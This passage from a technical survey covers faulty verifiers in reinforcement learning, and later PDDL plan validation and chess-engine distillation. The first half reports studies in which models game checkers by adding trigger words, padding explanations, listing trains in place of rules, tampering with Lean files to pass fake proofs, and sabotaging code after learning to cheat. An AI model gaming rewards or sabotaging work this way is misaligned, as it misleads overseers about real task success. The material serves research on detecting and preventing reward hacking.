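The log-odds of the trick start at $\log(0.01/0.99) \approx -4.6$ and reach 0, an even split, after $4.6/0.35 \approx 13$ steps. After another 13 steps, the trick makes up 99% of answers. Over those 26 steps the pass rate climbs from 31% to 99%, which looks like progress, but the share of right answers falls from 30% to less than 1%.

At the start, the checker accepts only about 1.4% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, so $J$ is nearly 0.99 and the checker looks excellent. The argument from $J$ fails because it compares right answers with wrong ones, and the model can't produce right answers at will. Its options are an honest attempt that passes 30% of the time and a trick that passes every time. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the trick would need about 92 steps to reach half of all answers, so tricks should spread fastest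 on hard tasks.

The 13 steps show the shape of the process, but they don't predict how long it would take. In the GRPO equation above, the change in log-odds also contains a factor of $p(1-p)$. A similar factor for the trick would be only about 0.01 at the start, so the trick would spread much more slowly at first. Training also can't reward a trick until the model produces it, so one that never appears can't spread. With 16 answers per question, a trick that makes up 1% of answers appears in about 15% of groups.

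### Which errors cause a collapse?

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to an exact checker. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for up to 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new questions at every step. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

False negatives, even extreme ones, only delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both models then got better at arithmetic.

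False positives were much worse. In one run the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and in another any answer that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. The model earned the first reward by putting "Certainly" in front of reasoning that was still mostly correct, but it earned the second by writing code it could not run and making up the output.

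Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. Let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain the trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect checker. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

The value is negative if answers with the trigger tend to be worse than average. When a trigger was common at the start, a negative value led to collapse and a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear, which is more encouraging than the worked example. A likely reason is that honest accuracy was rising quickly in these runs, so the trick's advantage was shrinking before the trick could spread.

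The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the final result. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. Cutting this range in half, to only answers above the right one or only answers below it, made the checker accept fewer wrong answers at first. But the final result was worse, probably because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

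Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for a measure that does predict the damage. Their model had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There were only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features had determined the decision. The exact scorer rewarded the model for citing those features and no others. They trained against this scorer and against several degraded versions of it for 150 steps, and the exact scorer also marked every answer in the background.

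Training on the exact score raised that score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One degraded scorer checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model trained on it ended with 0.940 from that scorer, but its exact score fell to 0.667. Citing nearly every feature always satisfies that check, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three mattered.

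Another degraded scorer checked only whether the model named the right decision. It soon passed every answer, and in 137 of 150 steps the answers' scores did not differ, which left the model nothing to learn from. A scorer with one rule missing did no harm, and neither did a language model acting as judge, since both still ranked good explanations above bad ones most of the time. Random noise did more harm than the theory of $J$ suggests. When the scorer had a 30% chance of misreading each feature, the true score fell to 0.641, about as low as with the scorer that the model had exploited. With ten features, though, even a 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of answers.

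The best predictor was the probability that a scorer prefers the worse of two explanations, combined with whether it tends to score too high or too low. Developers can measure both before training. Scorers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the scorer that encouraged padding did harm every time, clearly in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Five attempts to explain the difference failed. The measure therefore seems useful for predicting the kind of failure but not its severity.

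### Checkers with natural gaps

Injected errors may be easier to exploit than the ones developers leave by accident. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied an accidental gap in a benchmark of logic puzzles. The model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the labels, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes, even though it contains no general rule.

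To detect this, they renamed the trains and checked each answer again. Answers that list trains by name fail the second check, but answers that state a real rule still pass. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed only the original check, including 184 on the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 gave four such answers. GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 at its highest, so it used some of the extra reasoning to find the shortcut. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues classify as not trained with RLVR, gave none. That classification is partly a guess for OpenAI's models, and some RLVR models also gave no such answers.

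Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, one against the original checker and one against the checker with renamed trains. In the first run, the scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250, then separated, and were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. In the second run, the scores stayed together throughout.

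Some answers were phrased as rules but only listed particular cars. Helff and colleagues interpret this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. These answers might also be just another form that the checker accepted, since nothing in the reward favoured concealment.

Another naturally occurring weakness in a checker did almost no harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained one copy of a small model on 250 Python exercises with about three tests each, and a second copy on the same exercises with about 100 tests each. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On exercises that neither copy had seen, their scores differed by only 0.20 points, and a difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. The difference was similarly small for two other small models.

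The checker did reward bad code. An audit of 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones found that nearly half were wrong, while the rest had failed because of quirks in the stronger tests. But the proportion of wrongly rewarded programs was already at its usual level in the first training steps and did not grow. Untrained models made the same mistakes. Training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to produce more of them.

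The two studies are compatible if what matters is how many problems a trick works on. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so rewarding it on one makes the model more likely to do it on the others. A program that mishandles an edge case passes only because the tests for that one exercise miss the error, so the model learns little that would help it on other exercises. However, Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted 400 steps. A stronger model might learn something more general, such as how to guess what weak tests leave out.

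### Fake proofs in Lean

Models can exploit formal proof checking too. The kernel bugs of 2026 were hard to find, but in two known cases models that wrote Lean proofs exploited the software around the kernel instead.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Meituan trained to prove theorems. A proof earned a reward if the file compiled in Lean and the target theorem was still the one the model had been asked to prove. But the model could edit everything else in the file, including the definitions and commands before the theorem. This freedom was useful because long proofs often need extra definitions and lemmas.

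Around step 80, the pass rate on the training problems suddenly shot up. The team looked into it and found that the model was altering the material around the theorem so that fake proofs would pass. They wrote a stricter check, which parses the whole file into a tree and looks for signs of tampering, and restarted training from step 80 with the repaired reward. They then had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

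| Checks passed | Faulty reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Also keeps the target theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Also passes the strict check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The cheating model scored close to perfect on the original checks, but it produced 286 valid proofs by the strict check, compared with 499 from the repaired model. The comparison doesn't show whether the cheating model had lost skill or had only stopped gaining it, but either way the faulty reward reduced the number of valid proofs. After retraining, the repaired model still wrote 203 fake proofs that passed the two original checks and failed the strict one, although these no longer earned a reward. A check that looks for signs of tampering in a file may also miss kinds of tampering that its authors did not foresee. Tools such as comparator, which examine the exported statement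 and its axioms, depend less on anticipating each kind.

The team noticed something was wrong because the pass rate jumped. If the model had learned the same tricks gradually, the curve would have looked like ordinary progress.

The smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a simpler loophole. Lean normally reports when a proof contains a gap, but in version 4.9.0 one command could leave a gap without triggering the report, and some of the model's proofs relied on this. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) recounts that DeepSeek's researchers disclosed the problem themselves. The gap still appears in the list of axioms on which a proof depends, so checking that list reveals it.

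Vamshi and Yang did so for the same model's proofs on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university mathematics competition. They had to remove 4 supposed successes with 32 attempts per problem, and 8 with 128 attempts. When a search procedure guided the attempts by whether earlier ones had compiled, they had to remove 11 and 19. They don't claim that the search caused the increase. No training took place here, but more attempts still gave more false proofs, so sampling many answers and keeping one that passes also selects for the checker's mistakes.

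### Repairs

The most direct remedy is to find the checker's gaps before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, a method from software security that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs. Any wrong answer that the checker accepts points to a defect, such as running only the tests that the model can see. For the Python exercises, Zhang used an audit that took even less work, with 16 programs per exercise from the model before training. Exercises whose tests accepted more wrong programs in the audit also tended to be the ones where training later rewarded wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 weakest sets of tests would remove about half of the false rewards. Both methods find only the errors that their inputs trigger, and a model in training may produce very different inputs.

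If developers know $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$, they can also use them to correct the updates. The correction works when the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. According to Gupta and Joshi, one version failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates, and nobody had tested the method against errors a model can exploit.

A third possibility is to use a better checker some of the time, as Egashira and colleagues did by alternating their faulty checker with the exact one. Using the exact checker on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger word, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers.

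*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that some outside information about correctness is necessary. Suppose a checker gives the same verdicts in two worlds, but every answer it accepts is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training runs the same way in both and leaves the same records, so no monitor that sees only those records can tell the two worlds apart. By similar reasoning, no method that relies on the records alone can guarantee fewer false positives without also risking the rejection of right answers. The records can still be useful. Meituan's team became suspicious because of a curve, but they had to examine the proofs to learn what it meant.

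Moya and colleagues propose to get the missing information from audits, in which somebody or something establishes whether an accepted answer is really right. Their method, projected audit correction, changes the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\dot\theta = g - \lambda\left(I - \frac{g\,g^{\top}}{\|g\|^2}\right)\nabla p_H$$

Here $g$ is the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, $p_H$ is the probability of the wrong answers that the audits have caught, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Pushing $p_H$ down directly could also suppress right answers, because the same parameters produce both. The bracket removes the part of the push that would change the pass rate. If the checker never rejects right answers and the audits cover the wrong answers that the model produces, any probability the correction takes from accepted wrong answers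 must go to right ones.

One experiment used a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong. The model had also seen examples of copying the hint before this training. With ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With every accepted answer audited, 97.2% were correct, and with a random quarter audited, 95.2% were. Auditing a quarter worked so well partly because the model had one very common way to cheat. Random audits would take much longer to find a rare trick, and in harder tasks the audits would sometimes be wrong.

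There is still little evidence that defences against exploitable false positives work. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested such defences during training, each on one task or a few models.

### Does learned cheating spread to other behaviour?

The harm discussed so far is that the model does its task badly. A more serious worry is that a model rewarded for cheating also starts to behave badly in situations unrelated to the checker.

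MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model how to cheat on programming tasks, either in invented documents or in its prompts, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and feign good behaviour. As a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage code, including code for the study itself. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but much of its bad behaviour in agentic tasks remained.

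Three measures helped. The researchers stopped the model from cheating, made the safety training more varied, or used inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread. This suggests that the harm depends on how the model interprets cheating, which leads to wider bad behaviour when its instructions treat cheating as forbidden but not when they permit it. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, the study shows that this spread is possible, not how often it happens in ordinary training.

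If this explanation is right, the kind of false positive matters for safety as well as accuracy. People recognise it as cheating when a model tampers with its tests, but not when a genuine attempt at a program fails on an edge case and is rewarded anyway. Zhang makes this distinction but does not test whether it protects against wider misbehaviour.

Later studies have found that cheating can carry over in narrower ways. Arunkumar and colleagues took the model that had learned to pad its explanations and tried it on real access policies it had never seen, and it still cited nearly every feature. Its combined score on these policies was the highest of all the models tested because the score happened to reward long lists, so the padding was not visible in the average.

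Cheating can also pass from one model to another through training data. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study by Khalifa and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi survey, first trained six models on worked solutions written by another model, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not learned from such solutions also learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off. Removing the incorrect solutions that passed the checker prevented the inherited cheating, though this again requires a way to identify them.

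## What can planners and plan validators supervise?

Unlike a proof checker, a plan validator needs information about the physical world, because it checks actions such as moving a robot's arm or sending out a van. It gets this information from a domain model, so its verdicts are only as reliable as that model.

### How a validator checks a plan

In classical planning, the simplest kind, a state is a set of facts, such as "the van is at the depot", and anything outside the set is false. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen; additions, the facts it makes true; and deletions, the facts it makes false. The state is fully known, and the outcome of each action is certain.

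Most researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A domain file defines the types of objects, the possible facts and the actions. A problem file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is an action for loading a van:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?v - van ?l - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?l) (at ?v ?l))
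  :effect (and (in ?p ?v) (not (at ?p ?l))))
```

The names with question marks are slots for objects, and "not" marks a deletion. A package can be loaded only if it is in the same place as the van. Afterwards the package is in the van and no longer at that place.

Given a starting state $s_0$, a goal $G$ and a plan $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, a validator does the following:

1. It checks that the next action's preconditions hold in the current state, $\mathrm{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_i$, and rejects the plan if they don't.
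2. It updates the state by removing the deletions and putting in the additions: $s_{i+1} = (s_i \setminus \mathrm{del}(a_i)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a_i)$.
3. It repeats this for every action, then accepts the plan if the goal holds at the end, $G \subseteq s_n$.

The usual program for validating plans is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004. When VAL rejects a plan, it also gives a reason. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) lists three kinds of message: an unmet precondition, an unmet goal, and an action applied to the wrong type of object.

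Checking a plan takes one pass through it, so it is slow only if the plan is very long. Finding a plan can be much harder, because 100 facts that can each be true or false allow about $10^{30}$ states. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Particular domains can be much easier. Fast methods can find some plan in Blocksworld, a standard test in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, but Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is also PSPACE-complete.

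### A valid delivery with a broken vase

Suppose a van has to take a glass vase and a crate of paving slabs from a depot to a house. A language model proposes this plan:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load vase | Vase and van at depot | Vase in van; slabs and van at depot |
| Load slabs | Slabs and van at depot | Vase and slabs in van; van at depot |
| Drive to house | Van at depot | Vase and slabs in van; van at house |
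| Unload slabs | Slabs in van; van at house | Slabs and van at house; vase in van |
| Unload vase | Vase in van; van at house | Everything at house |

A validator accepts the plan because every precondition holds and the plan reaches the goal. The driver follows it, puts the slabs on top of the vase and delivers the vase broken. The domain model has no fact about fragility, and "vase at house" is true whether or not the vase is broken.

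To repair the model, its author could mark the vase as fragile and the slabs as heavy, and forbid loading anything heavy once something fragile is in the van. The plan above would then fail at its second action, while a plan that loads the slabs first would pass. The slabs could still slide into the vase on a sharp bend, and the model would need more facts to account for that.

If a developer used the original model to compute rewards, both loading orders would earn the same reward, so training would not favor the safe one. The validator works as specified, so testing it for bugs wouldn't reveal the problem.

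### Learning from a planner's solutions

Planners can produce many training examples. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, generated 40,000 problems in ten domains, had a planner solve them and checked every solution with the plan validator VAL. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to reproduce the solutions. On new problems from the same domains, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid, but none were valid on problems from two domains it had not seen.

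When the model failed on the new domains, it still wrote correct PDDL and mostly respected the preconditions, but it went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It was also sensitive to wording. When Belcamino and colleagues replaced meaningful names with arbitrary symbols in both training and testing, validity fell to 71.4% overall and from 98% to 0% in one domain. The training solutions were all correct, but a small model could imitate them without learning how to plan.

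The choice of problems also matters. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, trained small models to plan for robots under safety rules, such as tightening one nut before another. A planner first solved each problem without the rule. They kept the problem only if the rule made that solution invalid and another valid solution existed, so that a model couldn't succeed by ignoring the rule. In a comparison using a model with 4 billion parameters, they varied only the training examples:

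| Training examples | Valid and safe plans | Share of goal-reaching plans that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| Rules that changed the solution in half the problems | 53.0% | 5.4% |
| Rules that changed the solution in every problem | 59.0% | 0.8% |

All the examples were valid for their own problems. Those without safety rules simply gave the model no practice in following one.

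### Using the verdict as a reward

A validator can also score the model's own attempts. Belcamino and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with GRPO, the method from the last section. A valid plan earned 1, a well-formed plan that missed the goal earned 0.1, and one with an unmet precondition earned −0.1. Unreadable output earned 0, so it scored higher than a readable plan that couldn't be carried out. This seems to have done little harm, probably because the model already wrote well-formed plans. The share of valid plans rose from 51.9% to 80.1% in half a pass through the data, but it stayed at zero on the unseen domains.

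Xu and colleagues avoided this oddity by ranking the kinds of failure. Unreadable output earned −1, an unmet precondition between −0.9 and −0.7, a broken safety rule between −0.6 and −0.4, and a safe plan that missed the goal between −0.3 and −0.1. Within each range, a planner measured how far the attempt had got. If $d_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the length of the shortest plan from the start to the goal and $d_{\mathrm{res}}$ the length from the point of failure, progress is

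$$\phi = \frac{d_{\mathrm{init}} - d_{\mathrm{res}}}{d_{\mathrm{init}} + d_{\mathrm{res}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A plan that breaks a safety rule one step from the goal therefore still scores below a safe plan that gets nowhere. With this reward, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 59.0% to 70.5%, and two larger models reached 74.0% and 76.0%.

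Rewarding partial progress gives models new ways to hack the reward. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) measures progress against a reference plan. If it used the proportion of the model's own plan that worked, the model could score higher by writing a shorter plan that was probably wrong.

VAL's reasons for rejecting a plan are also useful for training. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) had models write out the state before and after every action so that VAL could check each step, and trained the models on VAL's feedback. With detailed error messages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 28% to 94% on Blocksworld, from 11% to 79% on Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane, and from 1% to 64% on a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. When VAL only marked each step as valid or invalid, the model scored 89%, 72% and 49% on the same three domains.

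### Proposing and criticising

The validator can also check plans while the system is in use. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loop for this. A language model suggests a plan, and critics examine it. Hard critics, such as VAL, check correctness. Soft critics judge matters such as style and can be language models. A controller collects the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every hard critic accepts the plan.

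If the hard critics are sound, every plan the loop returns is valid, however bad the language model is. But the loop isn't complete, because it returns nothing if the model never proposes a valid plan. In early tests with VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of Logistics problems, but only about 10% of Blocksworld problems with obscured names.

A better model makes the loop more useful. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on 110 large Blocksworld problems. It solved about 24% alone and 98.2% with a sound verifier in the loop. On Sokoban, the loop raised its score from 12.7% to 43.6%.

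They also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems that had no solution. It recognised 27 of them and wrote a full plan for 54. VAL would reject all 54 plans, but rejecting any number of plans doesn't show that no plan exists. Given enough time, a complete planner can show this by exhausting the possibilities.

Planners are also much faster where they apply. The planner Fast Downward solved all of a set of 600 small Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds each and solved 97.8%. Kambhampati and colleagues see the loop as most useful for problems that don't fit a planner's language, such as planning a holiday with a budget and a request for varied sights.

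### How well do current models plan?

Much of the pessimism about language models' ability to plan comes from PlanBench, a set of about 26,000 prompts that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built to test that ability. Models must write plans, find optimal plans, predict the results of actions, check plans and replan when something unexpected happens. A planner and a validator supply or check the answers. Some versions replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings, which makes no difference to a planner. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 4.3% of those with misleading names.

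Those numbers are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of them with obscured names.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 360 new ones in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked all the models' plans with VAL. The planners had 30 minutes per problem, and the models had no tools. Scorpion Maidu and LAMA are planners:

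| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But on the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than before. This is good evidence that large models can plan in ways that Belcamino's small model could not. Planners still need far less compute and are clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

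Xu and colleagues report much lower scores for newer models, 26.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. But they had the models answer without writing out their reasoning first, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models can do when allowed to reason.

### Does the guarantee belong to the checker?

Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that language models can't plan, which newer models' results have largely refuted. They made a separate claim that any guarantee of correctness comes from the critics and doesn't depend on how often the model fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner in the comparison but still produced no valid plan for 115 of 360 problems. A user can't tell from a high average score whether a particular plan is valid, but can check it with VAL, at least relative to the domain model.

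Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) describe a partial exception in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*. They had language models write Python programs that solve any problem in a domain, and they say these programs are provably sound relative to the PDDL domain without an external verifier. The guarantee comes from how the system builds and runs the programs rather than from a separate checker or trust in the language model's judgement. Like VAL's verdict, it depends on the domain model.

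The guarantee is less useful when the remaining errors come from outside the domain model. Xu and colleagues tested their system on a small robot arm that stacked blocks. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, turned photographs and written safety rules into a PDDL problem. The trained planner proposed plans, and the arm carried out only those that the verifier accepted. In 30 trials the verifier accepted 19 plans, but only 14 succeeded. In the other five, the arm placed a block too imprecisely or the stack went beyond its reach. These plans were valid but failed for reasons that the domain model left out, much like the delivery of the vase.

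### When a language model writes the domain model

Writing a domain model by hand is slow, and language models can now write much of it. Kambhampati and colleagues compare language models in this role to the knowledge engineers who once wrote rules for expert systems. In their framework, human experts still correct and approve the domain model once per domain, before any critic relies on it. Without that approval, the validator can only guarantee that a plan is correct according to a domain model that may be wrong.

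Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, measured how often this happens. Their system reads an ordinary description of a task and writes both PDDL files, and Fast Downward then looks for a plan. They tested the plans in separate environments with the correct rules, which the system couldn't see while writing. On 106 problems in four domains, with DeepSeek v4 Flash as the language model, the system produced 95 plans that worked and 9 that failed, and the planner found no plan for the other two. So about 9% of the plans failed even though the planner had derived them correctly from the files. One or two of these failures may have come from a step that translated plans into the environment's format. With the smaller Gemma 4 31b, about a third of the plans failed.

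Many of the errors were missing constraints. In one domain a robot moves rings between pegs, and the generated files often let it take a ring from underneath another. PDDLCoder catches some of these errors with a second language model, which checks the plan against the original description for impossible steps. Without this critic, failed plans rose from 9 to 28, and success in the ring domain fell from 93.3% to 40%. But the critic is also a learned model, so it can't restore the guarantee.

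Even so, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems, compared with 74.5% when the same language model wrote plans directly. Having a language model write the domain model can therefore make a system more reliable, but it does not guarantee that the system's plans will work.

Translating only the goal is easier. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models informal goals from video game testers, and each model translated more than 92% of them correctly. The errors came partly from ambiguous wording and partly from things the domain model couldn't express. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) also starts from a correct domain file, but finds that running a planner and adding critics' feedback still don't reliably recover the intended problem when it involves numerical quantities.

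A planner can succeed even when the files are wrong. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model writes both files and a verifier returns 1 if Fast Downward reaches the goal. If this were the whole reward, the model could earn it by inventing an action that has no preconditions and makes the goal true. In the delivery example, this action would put any package in any house. The planner would find a one-step plan, and VAL would accept it.

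A better test compares the new domain model with a trusted one, though anyone who already has a trusted model has little need for a generated one. *SPAR* (2025), a study of PDDL for drones, runs this test in both directions. It runs plans from the generated domain in the reference domain to find actions that the generated domain wrongly allows, and plans from the reference domain in the generated one to find actions that it wrongly forbids.

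Known good plans are easier to get, and *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses them as feedback on generated domains. But they can't reveal a missing precondition, because removing a precondition never makes a good plan invalid. The delivery model without fragility and the repaired model both accept the plan that loads the slabs first. To find the missing precondition, someone has to try the bad plan and recognize that it is bad.

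Language models were poor at finding such errors by reading the files. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a model judged whether PDDL domains contained errors of meaning and was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Newer models are probably better at this, as they are at planning. Human review is more practical here than for individual plans, because one correction to a domain file fixes every later plan that relies on it. But a missed error affects all those plans too, and to catch the one in the loading action above, a reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

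## Are game engines, simulators and symbolic solvers reliable teachers?

Chess engines are attractive teachers because they can score every legal move in a position, which gives a learner much more information per example than a plan validator's pass or fail. How far developers can trust those scores depends on how the engine computes them.

### Exact answers, estimates and simulations

Some engines give exact answers. An endgame tablebase lists the result under perfect play for every chess position with up to a certain number of pieces, seven in the largest complete ones. The program that builds it starts from the checkmates and works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The results are exact only for the rules the programmer wrote down. A chess player can claim a draw after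 fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and some older tablebases ignored this rule, so a few of their wins are draws in a real game.

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, can't search to the end of the game from most positions. It looks ahead along many lines, uses a small neural network to evaluate the positions where it stops, and works back to a score for the current one. The score is an estimate that can change if the engine gets more time. Such estimates can be worse than people assume. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes how Romein and Bal compared the top two programs for awari, an African board game, with a database of perfect play. The programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, although people had thought them almost perfect.

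A simulator predicts what a machine would do in the physical world, usually by applying equations of motion over many small time steps. It may solve these equations very accurately, but they simplify effects such as friction and collisions. As with a planner's domain model, someone has to compare the results with the real world to find out what the equations leave out.

### AlphaGeometry's division of labour

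AlphaGeometry, the olympiad geometry system from the first section, relies on an exact engine. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the engine's two parts, an algebraic component and a deductive database that applies geometric rules. The language model's only role is to suggest extra points when the engine gets stuck. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead the system to accept a false conclusion, because the engine still has to derive every conclusion.

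The successor, AlphaGeometry2, has a richer formal language, a faster engine and more training data. It solves 84% of the geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2000 and 2024, according to *GenesisGeo* (2025). *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) reports that the system's language can express roughly 88% of those problems. If both figures are right, the system solves about 95% of the problems it can express, and about three quarters of its failures are problems that its language can't express.

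The language model may also matter less than it first seemed. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents HAGeo, which chooses the extra points with heuristics instead of a language model and also reaches gold-medallist level. It runs its deductions about 20 times faster than the original AlphaGeometry engine.

Translating problems into the engine's language is now the harder part, and *NL2AGBench* (2026) calls it a key bottleneck. HAGeo's developers translated 409 problems for a new benchmark with help from language models, checked them numerically and then corrected them by hand. The manual correction was necessary because a numerical check can show that a statement holds in a figure, but not that the figure matches the problem.

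### Learning chess from Stockfish's scores

To train a network on an engine's estimates, developers have to turn each score into a target. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion scores for moves in about 530 million positions. Running the evaluations one at a time would have taken about 24 years.

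Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converts a score $c$ into an estimated chance of winning:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and one of three pawns becomes 75%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a network to predict the right bin from a position and a move. Neighbouring bins got some credit, so a near miss was penalised less than a large error. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the best, without looking further ahead.

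The largest network had 270 million parameters and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Few of the positions in a new game appear in the training data, so it can't have relied on memory. In a tournament between programs, though, it was well behind its teacher:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Student network, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
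| Leela Chess Zero's value network, no search | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

A gap of 412 points implies, by the usual formula for chess ratings, that the student would score only about 9% against Stockfish. The student made occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may exploit more reliably than people do. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.

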